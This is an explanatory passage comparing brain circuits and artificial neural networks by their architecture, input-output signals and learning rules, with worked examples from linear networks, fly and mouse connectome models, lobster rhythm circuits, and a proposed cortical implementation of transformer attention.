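# Comparing brain circuits and AI circuits by architecture, input-output signals and learning rule

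## The three parts of a circuit comparison

Artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, took their name and first design from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logical device that either fires or does not, and argued that a network of these cells could do simple calculations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how influence has since run in both directions. Image-recognition software stacks layers that respond to increasingly complex features, much as the cat's visual system does, and neuroscientists now use AI systems to model parts of the brain.

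Claims such as "the visual cortex works like an image-recognition network" are hard to check. The two systems might share their wiring, the task they perform or the way they learn, and any of these can be true without the others. A circuit here means a set of connected neurons, biological or artificial, that turns input signals into output signals. One remedy is to compare brain and AI circuits separately on their architecture, their input and output signals, and their learning rule.

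### Artificial circuits

Artificial circuits are made of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit receives several numbers and multiplies each by a weight, which is the strength of that connection. It adds up the products, usually with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The signals of the units between input and output make up the network's internal activity. The weights start out random, and the network does nothing useful at first. Learning changes the weights until the output improves by some measure.

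Networks differ in how their units connect. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture. Units at different patches share the same weights, so a detector for horizontal edges works anywhere in the image. A recurrent network has feedback loops through which its earlier activity influences its later activity, so it can process a sentence one word at a time. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, takes in a whole stretch of text at once. It combines information from many positions by attention, which weights each position by an amount the network computes from the input.

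### Uniform wiring, many functions

Two structures hold nearly all of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet, which people need for seeing, speaking and planning. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has almost four times as many neurons as the neocortex, and scientists long regarded it as a centre for movement. The local wiring within each structure is fairly uniform, but the functions vary widely. For example, *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020) reviews work by Imamizu and Higuchi, who found separate learned models of many different tools in the cerebellum, in regions that largely overlap with those for language.

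Neuroscientists have long tried to explain how one wiring plan can do so many jobs in the brain. AI offered little help while each network had a single function. That changed around 2018, when general-purpose networks appeared, and transformers of much the same design now handle text, images and robot action planning. Shogo and Keiko Ohmae, neuroscientists at the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, reasoned that if uniform artificial circuits are versatile too, the reasons for their versatility may carry over to the brain. They also argue that brain and AI circuits have converged on similar solutions, but their method of comparison does not depend on that claim.

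The premise of uniformity is open to some doubt. In *Where are the cores in this thing?*, Gardner (2022) asked whether nervous systems reuse a small set of standard circuits and computations or whether evolution builds each circuit ad hoc from common components. At a 2019 symposium, 90% of attendees voted for the first view, conservation. Gardner judged that the evidence could not yet settle the question, and that a standard handbook describing more than a hundred small circuits rarely explains what they compute. Similar wiring in two patches of neocortex is therefore a reason to look for a shared computation, but it does not prove that one exists.

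### Architecture, input-output signals and learning

*The brain versus AI* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2024) divided circuit comparisons into architecture, input-output signals and learning rule because reviewers tended to produce lists of scattered similarities when brain and AI resembled each other only in part. Earlier reviews had concentrated on easier comparisons, such as vision, where the two are alike in most respects. *The brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2025) kept the same three parts and gave a reason for each.

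Architecture covers which kinds of units a circuit has, how they connect, and which connections can change. Cell types and anatomy fix all of this in the brain, whereas an engineer can choose it to suit the task in an AI circuit. Architecture limits what a circuit can compute, however much it is trained. For example, a network that receives one word at a time and has no loop to retain earlier words must give the same output for "bank" whether the previous word was "river" or "savings".

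The Ohmaes argue that input and output signals matter because a circuit's purpose is to transform one into the other, so the signals correspond one-to-one to its function. But the kinds of signal alone don't determine the function. A language network takes in words and puts out a probability for each possible next word both before training, when its predictions are worthless, and after. Its function is determined by the input-output mapping, meaning which output it gives for each input. A claim that a brain area and a network "have the same inputs and outputs" may mean only that they handle the same kinds of signal, which is much weaker than saying they share a mapping. Gardner remarks that an input-output table, even a complete one, describes a circuit without analysing it, since it disregards the wiring that produces the outputs.

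The comparison includes learning because circuits with similar inputs and outputs can still process the signals differently. Ohmae and Ohmae's best example is face recognition. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, learned from pictures labelled by humans. The labels included cats but not human faces, and its highest convolutional layer developed units that responded to cat faces but none that specifically recognised human ones. In the same year, a group at Google trained a deep autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by reproducing its own input, and found units for both. Convolutional networks that learned without labels also developed units for human faces, so Ohmae and Ohmae attribute the difference to learning rather than architecture.

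The illustration is suggestive, but it changes the output signals as well as the learning, since AlexNet outputs probabilities for a thousand categories and an autoencoder outputs a picture. The learning part of a comparison also combines two things that can vary independently. The objective is the quantity that learning improves, such as the accuracy of labels or of next-word prediction. The learning rule is the procedure that decides how much each connection changes. A convolutional network can learn with or without labels using backpropagation, the standard rule in AI, which sends the output error backwards through the layers to compute every weight change. Only the objective differs between those two cases. Somebody who reports that the brain and a network "learn in the same way" could mean that they share an objective, a learning rule, or both.

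### Two other ways to divide a circuit

The best-known scheme for explaining information-processing systems comes from Marr's *Vision* (1982), which separates three levels and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The first level is the computational theory, which covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these requirements define addition. The second level is the representation and algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and carrying from right to left. The third is the physical device. Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely. For example, a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register on different hardware.

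The two schemes only partly match. The input-output mapping is the "what" of Marr's top level, while the "why" is closer to an objective. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) matches the objective of a neural circuit to that level. Architecture spans the lower two levels. An artificial network's wiring diagram belongs to the algorithm, because the network is a calculation that can run on many different chips, whereas the brain's wiring diagram is also its hardware.

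Learning has no level of its own in Marr's scheme, and his account of vision does not dwell on how an animal learns to see. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, called this a surprising omission, and his opinion carries some weight because he worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s. He proposed adding learning above the computational level, and evolution above learning. Two colleagues objected in remarks printed with the paper. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has its own theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it makes more sense as a second column beside vision than as another level on top. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is anything other than one more learning algorithm. Nishihara's objection seems right, and it also bears on the Ohmaes' work, since a separate column for learning would have the objective in the top row and the learning rule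 in the row below.

Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, proposed describing brain circuits by their objective functions, learning rules and architectures, the three things that a designer of artificial networks specifies before training starts. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had earlier hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions (objectives) that differ between regions and over development. On this view, the input-output mapping results from the other choices, so it does not need to be listed separately. Some researchers would add training data to the list. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the data as an undeniable part of deep learning that is hard to describe compactly, and *Beyond the reducing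 valve* outlines a research programme that counts them as a fourth dimension.

Richards and colleagues' division suits someone who builds a model from scratch and then checks it against the brain. The Ohmaes' division suits someone who starts from living tissue, because an experimenter can record the signals that enter and leave a circuit but has to infer its objective. A comparison can also use the Ohmaes' three parts and state the objective and the learning rule separately under learning, which leaves out the least.

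### Two networks that agree on every part

None of these lists includes the weights. Architecture determines which connections exist and which can change, and the learning rule determines how they change. The weights at a given moment result from both, together with the objective, the data and their initial values.

In a linear network with one input x, one middle unit, one output y and no bias terms, the middle unit has the value w1·x and the output is y = w2·w1·x. Network A has w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, and network B has w1 = 6 and w2 = 1. Both compute y = 6x, so they give the same output for every input. But when x = 1, the middle unit's value is 2 in A and 6 in B.

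Now let both networks learn from the same example, an input of 1 with a target output t = 7. The objective is to reduce the loss ½(t − y)². The learning rule is gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed networks of this kind, and for two weights and a learning rate η their equations reduce to

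Δw1 = η · (t − y) · w2 · x  and  Δw2 = η · (t − y) · w1 · x.

The change in each weight depends on the size of the other. At a learning rate of 0.01 and with an error of 1, A's weights move to 2.03 and 3.02, and its output rises to about 6.13. B's weights move to 6.01 and 1.06, and its output rises to about 6.37. The change in output is roughly proportional to w1² + w2², which is 13 for A and 37 for B, so B learns almost three times as fast.

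| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w1 and w2 | 2 and 3 | 6 and 1 |
| Output for x = 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Middle unit for x = 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Output after one step towards 7 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| Steps that halve the error | 5 | 2 |
| Middle unit when the output reaches 7 | 2.22 | 6.03 |

Further training does not make the weights of A and B converge. Saxe and colleagues showed that w1² − w2² stays constant when training steps are small. This difference is −5 for A and 35 for B, so they arrive at the same answer with different weights and different internal activity. Although A and B share an architecture, an objective, a learning rule and an initial input-output mapping, an experimenter could tell them apart by recording from the middle unit or by teaching them something new.

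Larger networks have far more of this freedom. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied linear networks with one middle layer, whose weights form two tables of numbers, W1 and W2. Multiplying W1 by any invertible table Q and W2 by the inverse of Q changes the middle layer but not the output. (With single weights, multiplying w1 by 3 and dividing w2 by 3 turns A into B.) They picked weights for which the middle layer's responses to a set of items, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant, while the network still solves its task perfectly. As a biological parallel, they cite simulated nerve cells, and small networks of them, that behave almost identically despite considerable variation in their make-up. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that the relative size of the starting weights in successive layers can drastically change both the learning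 trajectory and the internal activity.

This freedom has a limit that may matter for brains. If small random disturbances hit every weight, as they plausibly do in living synapses, the output error again grows with w1² + w2². B's error is therefore larger than A's, and the most robust network with the same mapping has two equal weights of about 2.45. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that robustness to input noise leaves internal activity free to vary, while robustness to weight noise forces the middle layer into a pattern that reflects the task. If evolution or learning has selected brain circuits for robustness to weight noise, their internal activity is more informative than the elephant example would suggest.

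Researchers leave weights out of their descriptions mainly because weights are hard to summarise, whether or not they matter. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all of them and still be unable to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They argued that this is because most of what a trained network contains comes from the world, which is full of particular facts (that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them) with no short formula behind them. They concluded that neuroscience should ask how the brain learns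 to work before asking how it works.

That is a good argument about what people can grasp and communicate, but it does not make two circuits with the same recipe interchangeable. Nobody could predict from the recipe alone that B will learn faster than A.

### Are artificial neurons too simple to compare?

Some scientists think the comparison starts from a false analogy. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems work. Real neurons do more than switch on and off. A maggot neuron that only signals when the body has stretched too far has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and its firing rate varies with the amount of stretch. A modern deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. The brain also depends on neuromodulators, slow-acting molecules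 that spread over whole regions and change how circuits behave within seconds to minutes. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, sees no place for them in an artificial network and prefers to treat such networks as a different kind of information-processing object, interesting in their own right.

Researchers who make the comparisons concede most of this. Jenelle Feather, a computational neuroscientist, answers that today's networks are still much closer to parts of a real brain than any earlier model. Thomas Naselaris describes comparing two such poorly understood systems as the myopic leading the myopic, but he still expects to gain from it.

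The objection hardly affects claims about input-output mappings, which two circuits can share whatever they are made of. It is serious for architecture, because it calls into question what should count as a unit. If a network of five to eight layers can do the work of one neuron, then a single artificial unit is a poor model of a cell, but a small network may be a fair one, and the comparison has to be made at that scale. Neuromodulators are harder to account for because they change a circuit's responses without travelling along its wiring, so a comparison that lists only units, connections and weights leaves them out.

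## Comparing architecture: wiring, cell types and feedback loops

Besides cell types, connections and feedback loops, an architectural comparison lists the places where learning can occur. These are the hardest to establish in living tissue. An engineer knows which weights training will change. An anatomist can trace a connection between two neurons under an electron microscope and measure its size, but the image does not show whether experience can alter it. (The cerebellum, where physiologists have studied the learning sites for decades, is a partial exception.)

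Neuroscientists also look for recurring wiring patterns that are larger than one cell but smaller than a whole circuit. Stanford HAI's *Modeling AI on the Language of Brain Circuits and Architecture* (2021) summarises a review by the neurobiologist Liqun Luo, who compares neurons to letters, small wiring patterns to words and larger arrangements to sentences. One "word" is lateral inhibition, in which an active cell quiets its neighbours. One "sentence" is the topographic map, in which neighbouring cells in one layer connect to neighbouring cells in the next. Convolutional networks use the topographic map, but Luo thinks AI researchers mostly skip these intermediate patterns and compensate with computing power.

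### From simple cells to the convolutional network

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they named simple cells, responded to a line or edge at one angle in one place. Complex cells also responded to one angle, but they kept responding if the line moved a little. To explain the difference, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives input from many simple cells that respond to the same angle at different positions. If five simple cells detect a vertical line at five neighbouring places, a complex cell that fires whenever any of them fires will detect the line at any of those places.

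In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this scheme into an artificial network, the neocognitron. Its layers alternate between units that detect a feature, like simple cells, and units that pool the detectors at nearby positions, like complex cells. Because this pair of layers repeats, later layers respond to combinations of features and tolerate larger shifts in position. Convolutional networks kept the alternation and learned their detectors by backpropagation. The Google autoencoder that developed units that respond to cat faces in 2012 also used a pooling stage derived from the neocognitron, as Ohmae and Ohmae note.

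Engineers copied stacked layers, small patches of input and pooling from the brain, so these features are poor evidence that the brain and AI converged on the same solution. The features that the engineers left out are more informative.

### What the convolutional network leaves out

Units at different positions in a convolutional network share their weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 detectors with 363 weights each (an 11 by 11 patch in three colours), and it applies them at 3,025 positions. The layer therefore has about 35,000 weights instead of the roughly 105 million it would need with separate weights at every position. The brain has no known way to copy a change at one synapse, the junction between two neurons, to thousands of others across the visual field. Ohmae and Ohmae consider unshared weights more biologically plausible and add that they can make recognition more robust.

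This mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Every part of the visual field receives edges at every angle, so detectors that learn separately can end up similar. One autoencoder in the Ohmaes' review developed detectors for horizontal stripes all over the image without weight sharing. Weight sharing probably doesn't describe how the brain's detectors arise, but it may be a fair approximation of the result.

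With few exceptions, a cortical neuron either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them, a rule called Dale's law. A unit in a convolutional network can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. Dale's law alone does not limit what a network can compute, because each such unit can be replaced with two that have the same inputs, one that only excites and one that only inhibits.

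The lack of specialised inhibitory cells is a bigger difference. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) simulated about 67,000 neurons of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Their model has 19 cell types, 13 of them inhibitory. When they silenced the inhibitory cells with the strongest outgoing connections, about 1% of the network, firing rose across the simulated circuit and cells became less selective for angle. When they silenced the inhibitory cells with the weakest outgoing connections, excitatory cells in the upper layers fired less, probably because the silenced cells mainly restrain other inhibitory cells.

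In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, recurrent networks with biological constraints were better than standard recurrent networks at predicting the effects of switching neurons on or off with light.

### What feedback loops add

A standard convolutional network processes each image in a single pass from input to output. The visual cortex has loops within areas, where cells connect to each other, and between areas, where higher areas send connections back to lower ones.

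In a simple recurrent network, the activity changes at each time step by the rule

x(t+1) = σ(W · x(t) + b),

where x(t) lists the activity of all units, W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and σ is a simple function that the network applies to each sum. Three steps of this rule are the same calculation as three layers without loops, if every layer has the weights W. For a still image and a fixed number of steps, then, loops cannot compute anything that a deeper network without loops could not. Their benefit is that a few units can do the work of many layers, and that the response to one input can depend on earlier ones.

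In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) tested how wiring affects what very small networks can compute. They trained every possible wiring of three neurons (64 in total) on all 256 yes-or-no functions of three inputs, and every wiring of four neurons (4,096) on all 65,536 functions of four inputs. Each network received the input as its starting activity, ran for three steps and then produced an output. Most networks could compute only a few functions exactly. The best ones tended to contain loops of two or three neurons, and some sparse networks did better than denser ones.

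The test accounts for part of this advantage. No neuron connected to itself, and the input was present only at the start, so it could affect the answer only along a path of exactly three connections. Three neurons without a loop have no path that long, so such a network gives the same answer to every input. The results for larger networks are more informative, because those networks can have long paths without loops. Networks with short loops still outperformed loop-free ones, and adding a few sparsely connected interneurons (cells that pass signals only within the circuit) greatly increased what the networks could compute. However, the functions were arbitrary tables of answers, and images are far more regular, so the study does not show that a visual system needs loops to recognise a still picture.

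The case for recurrence is stronger in motion detection. The circuit must compare the present image with an earlier one, so it needs some form of memory, either in loops or in neurons whose activity fades slowly.

### A model built from the fly's wiring map

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) uses such maps to build a recurrent network of the fruit fly's motion pathways. Each unit represents a neuron in the optic lobe, the visual centre behind the eye, and two units connect only where the maps show synapses between their neurons. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

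The maps give the number of synapses between two cells, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each cell reacts. The team assumed that cells of one type react alike, and that all synapses between the same two types are equally strong. They also treated the optic lobe as a lattice of 721 identical columns. Real columns are nearly identical, so the anatomy justifies weight sharing here, but not in the cortex. These assumptions reduced the unknown numbers from more than a million to 734. The team set these by training the network with backpropagation to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

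They trained 50 such models from different starting points and compared the ten best at the task with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had already established for 32 cell types whether the cell prefers light getting brighter or dimmer, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that cells called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion, while the cells that feed them do not. One input cell, Tm4, responded to flashes in the wrong way. The team then withheld some of the information to find out what the predictions depended on:

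| What the model had | Prefers brighter or dimmer | Whether T4 and T5 detect direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on motion | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the unknowns | accurate | poor | poor |
| Cell-to-cell connections and their signs but no synapse counts, trained | accurate | accurate | poor |
| Only which cell types connect, trained | poor | poor | poor |

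The wiring and the task together did not determine the activity. In real flies, the cell type T4c responds to upward motion. Across the 50 models, it was tuned to upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the correct tuning did slightly better. The upward and downward versions differed in whether two types of input cell, Mi4 and Mi9, preferred light or dark. When the team kept only the models with the correct T4c tuning, Mi4 and Mi9 also had the correct preferences. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work that likewise found that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one occurs.

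Wiring constrains a network's activity more when it is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by rebuilding artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, using only each network's wiring and task. The median correlation between the activity of original and rebuilt units was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When they also used estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the fly's wiring, without training a network, that six other cell types encode the orientation of a stimulus. Experimenters can test that prediction by recording from the cells.

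A wiring map that predicts activity does not necessarily make learning easier. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained the fly network and a randomly connected network to report the direction of moving edges. The fly wiring had no advantage when both networks started from fresh values. It had a lower error after five training steps (0.514 versus 0.698) when both started from values that earlier training had fitted to the fly wiring.

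The fly network also had lower activity at first. This difference disappeared in a comparison with a stricter control, in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but some of its partners changed. Even this control was not very strict, because Dhiman made 250,000 swaps of two connections each in a network of 1.5 million, which left at least two-thirds of the fly's connections in place. The comparison also covers only the first ten training steps, so a benefit could still appear later.

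### The wiring map of the mouse visual cortex

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* introduced the MICrONS dataset in 2025, which combines a wiring map with recordings from the same animal. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from about a cubic millimetre of its brain.

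In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Fahey and colleagues used the data to find out which neurons connect. For each of 148 neurons, they compared the cells it formed synapses on with cells whose branches came within 5 micrometres of its output fibre but received no synapse from it. The connected cells' responses to videos were more similar to the neuron's own. This "like-to-like" rule held within and between areas, including feedback connections from higher areas to primary visual cortex.

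Cells that responded to similar features were more likely to be connected, but closeness in the visual field did not predict a synapse. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea of pooling inputs that share a preference but come from scattered positions, although the rule is a general tendency and not a map from simple cells to complex ones. Synapse size was only very weakly correlated with response similarity (0.032 across 6,608 connected pairs). *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* also reports the like-to-like preference in 706 connected pairs, but they come from the same mouse.

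Ding and colleagues also trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to label images. Like-to-like connections became more common during training, and removing them hurt accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This resemblance to the brain is as much about weights as about architecture, because the team counted two units as connected when the weight between them passed a threshold. It also isn't specific to one network design, since Hopfield networks, an older type of recurrent memory model, have like-to-like connections by construction.

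*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) instead built the positions, wiring and responses of MICrONS neurons into recurrent networks. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, such networks outperform unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks. Dhiman's results are a reason to look closely at the control networks in any such comparison.

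The mouse model of Ito and colleagues, which draws partly on MICrONS, shows that different wiring rules can produce similar activity. They trained ten versions to reproduce recorded firing rates and selectivity while keeping synapse strengths within the range measured by physiologists, and another ten without that restriction. The two sets matched the recordings about equally well, and their median scores differed by 0.04 or less. Among excitatory cells in the upper layers, connections in the restricted models were stronger between cells that preferred similar directions of motion, while connections in the unrestricted models were weaker between cells that preferred similar angles.

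### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) demonstrated the same problem in a much smaller circuit, a cluster of neurons that drives the lobster's stomach. Three groups of cells in the circuit fire one after another in a steady rhythm. The team simulated it with three model neurons and seven synapses. Four synapses could each take five strengths and three could each take six, which gives 135,000 combinations. Pairing these with 150 combinations of model neurons gives 20,250,000 circuits.

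Of these, 452,516 (2.2%) produced a rhythm that fell within the range of recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They included all 150 combinations of neurons. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength that the team had tried, from zero, which means no synapse, to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. So circuits with different wiring diagrams can produce a normal rhythm. The seventh synapse was weak in nearly all the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters.

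However, circuits with identical synapses but different model neurons sometimes behaved quite differently. Some had silent cells and others fired in the wrong order. This is a good reason to list cell types separately in an architectural comparison, since all of these circuits would have the same connection diagram.

A circuit's parameters can vary widely even when its output is tightly constrained. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, simulated circuits had to match the timing of the lobster's rhythm closely, yet seven of their 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. Disturbing a circuit reveals more about it than observing it does. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into one neuron of a rhythmic network, which shifts the timing of the rhythm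 and so reveals connection strengths that can't be seen in the undisturbed rhythm. Recordings of internal activity also help, although similarity scores have their own problems identifying the right architecture.

### Comparing graph statistics

A transformer and the cortex have no matching units, so researchers can't compare their wiring diagrams unit by unit. Some instead reduce both systems to graphs (sets of points with links between them) and compare the graphs' summary statistics.

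In *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for 151 transformer models with a total of 62,480 attention heads. Heads are attention operations that run side by side within each layer. For each head, the team drew a graph whose points are positions in the input (50 for text, 197 for images). The links show how strongly the positions attend to each other based on position alone, without any actual text or image.

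The brain graphs came from scans of 1,042 adults at rest. Each point is a region of the cortex, and each link is the correlation between two regions' activity. The regions are sorted into seven established networks. Five numbers describe each graph, including how often a point's neighbours also link to each other and the average length of the shortest route between two points. Each head is scored by how similar its five numbers are to those of each brain network.

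Language models scored high, with 53% to 89% of their heads, depending on model type, in the most brain-like of four groups. Vision models varied widely. The similarities exceeded those with randomised brain graphs. But three of the five numbers correlate strongly with each other, and two dimensions account for 96% of the variation in the scores, so the measure contains less information than it seems to. Among 30 vision models, the correlation between score and accuracy at labelling images was 0.27, which was not statistically significant.

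Chen and colleagues warn that two networks can match on all these measures and still carry out entirely different computations. For example, a unit that adds two inputs and a unit that subtracts one from the other have the same graph if the links record only strength, not sign. Social and transport networks also have many of these properties.

Neither kind of graph is a wiring diagram. Two brain regions can have correlated activity without a direct connection. A transformer's architecture permits links between positions in general, and each head's distinctive pattern comes from its trained weights.

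Graph statistics can mislead about how far signals spread, even when they come from a wiring diagram. Analyses of the fly connectome find short paths between almost any two neurons. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled the activity that this wiring would produce and found small, independent groups of neurons, where stimulating one group has little effect on cells outside it. Experiments that stimulate neurons in living flies would show how far signals travel.

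## Could the cortex compute attention as a transformer does?

Graph statistics cannot show whether the cortex and a transformer carry out the same operation. Since 2021, several groups have tried a more direct approach, breaking attention into multiplications, sums and a division and looking for brain cells that could do each one.

### The attention operation

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in a text and patches in an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers, x. An attention head multiplies x by three tables of trained weights to get three new lists, the token's query, key and value:

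q = W_Q · x,  k = W_K · x,  v = W_V · x.

To update token i, the head compares its query with the key of every token j. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives a score, q_i · k_j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)  and  y_i = Σ_j α_ij · v_j.

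(Practical transformers also divide each score by a constant, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

Suppose an attention head is updating "bank" in the phrase "river bank". Let the query of "bank" be (1, 1), the key of "river" (2, 1) and the key of "bank" (0, 1). The scores are 1·2 + 1·1 = 3 for "river" and 1·0 + 1·1 = 1 for "bank". Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are (4, 0) for "river" and (0, 4) for "bank", the output is (3.52, 0.48). The new representation of "bank" comes mostly from the value of "river", so later layers can treat the word as the edge of a river.

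An ordinary connection keeps its strength once training ends, but the link from "river" to "bank" depends on both words. Replacing "river" with "savings" would change the weights α, although W_Q, W_K and W_V stay the same. Ohmae and Ohmae point out that attention can be rewritten as a two-layer network, so neurons could in principle compute it. It would be awkward for them, though, because the head needs every token at once, including words that arrived seconds ago, and has to divide by a sum over all of them. The total work of attention also grows with the square of the text's length, as Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, while a recurrent network does the same amount of work for each new token.

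### A circuit of cortex and thalamus

*Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (Granier and Senn, 2025) assigns each step of attention to cells in the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area. The main component of the proposed circuit is the pyramidal cell, the cortex's most common excitatory neuron. It receives input through basal dendrites, the branches near its cell body, and through apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the cortex.

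The circuit has one macrocolumn, a patch of cortex a fraction of a millimetre wide, for each token that it updates. Each macrocolumn contains one microcolumn, a thin vertical group of about 100 neurons, for each token that could contribute. For "river bank", the macrocolumn that updates "bank" therefore has a "river" microcolumn and a "bank" microcolumn. With the numbers above, it works as follows:

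1. Upper-layer pyramidal cells (layers 2 and 3) receive the query at their basal dendrites and the key at their apical dendrites, and fire in proportion to the product. Two cells in the "river" microcolumn fire at 1·2 = 2 and 1·1 = 1. Their counterparts in the "bank" microcolumn fire at 0 and 1.
2. Inhibitory cells pool the activity of all these cells, 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, and divide each cell's activity by the total. This leaves 0.5 and 0.25 in the "river" microcolumn, and 0 and 0.25 in the other.
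3. Deep pyramidal cells in layer 5a receive the value at their basal dendrites and the summed upper-layer activity at their apical dendrites. They multiply the two, which gives 0.75 · (4, 0) = (3, 0) for "river" and 0.25 · (0, 4) = (0, 1) for "bank".
4. A different type of deep pyramidal cell, in layer 5b, adds up the results from all microcolumns and sends out (3, 1).

The result differs from (3.52, 0.48) because the circuit computes linear attention, a variant without the exponential. Softmax needs the exponential of each complete score. In this circuit the complete score first appears in the apical dendrites of the deep cells, where the upper-layer signals meet, and inhibitory cells have no obvious way to pool a signal inside other cells' dendrites. Linear attention instead applies a simple function φ to each number in the query and the key, to make it positive, and uses the weights

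α_ij = φ(q_i) · φ(k_j) / Σ_m φ(q_i) · φ(k_m).

The divisor is now just the total firing of the upper-layer cells, which inhibitory cells can pool directly. (In the example φ leaves the numbers as they are, since none is negative.)

Unlike a softmax head, a linear head with this φ cannot single out one token just by using larger queries. If the query doubles to (2, 2), the softmax weights move from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.98 and 0.02, while the linear weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25.

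Granier and Senn match each attention head to a cortical area. One part of the thalamus sends the same tokens to several areas, each of which has its own weights. The layer 5b cells of those areas project to another part of the thalamus, which adds up their outputs. In vision, for example, separate areas could handle shape, colour and motion.

For n tokens, each area needs n macrocolumns of n microcolumns, or n² microcolumns in total. The part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers comes close to this, with 33 macrocolumns that are each about 0.2 millimetres wide and have room for roughly 33 microcolumns. At 100 neurons per microcolumn, that is about 100,000 neurons per area, so a mouse cortex of about 10 million neurons could hold around 100 heads.

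The match of 33 with 33 is encouraging but loose, because the second number is an estimate of how many microcolumns of typical width fit into the space. The figure of 100 heads also assumes that every area resembles the whisker area. A context of 33 tokens is short, and at the same density a single head for 1,000 tokens would need 100 million neurons, ten times the number in the whole mouse cortex.

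### Measured anatomy and untested assumptions

Physiologists have measured several of the components separately, and Granier and Senn draw on their results:

- Input to the apical dendrites multiplies the firing of deep pyramidal cells.
- Upper-layer pyramidal cells control how strongly deep cells respond, as an experiment that silenced them with light showed.
- Recordings from the upper layers show inhibition that divides activity.
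- The layer 5a cells connect to the layer 5b cells, but not the other way round.
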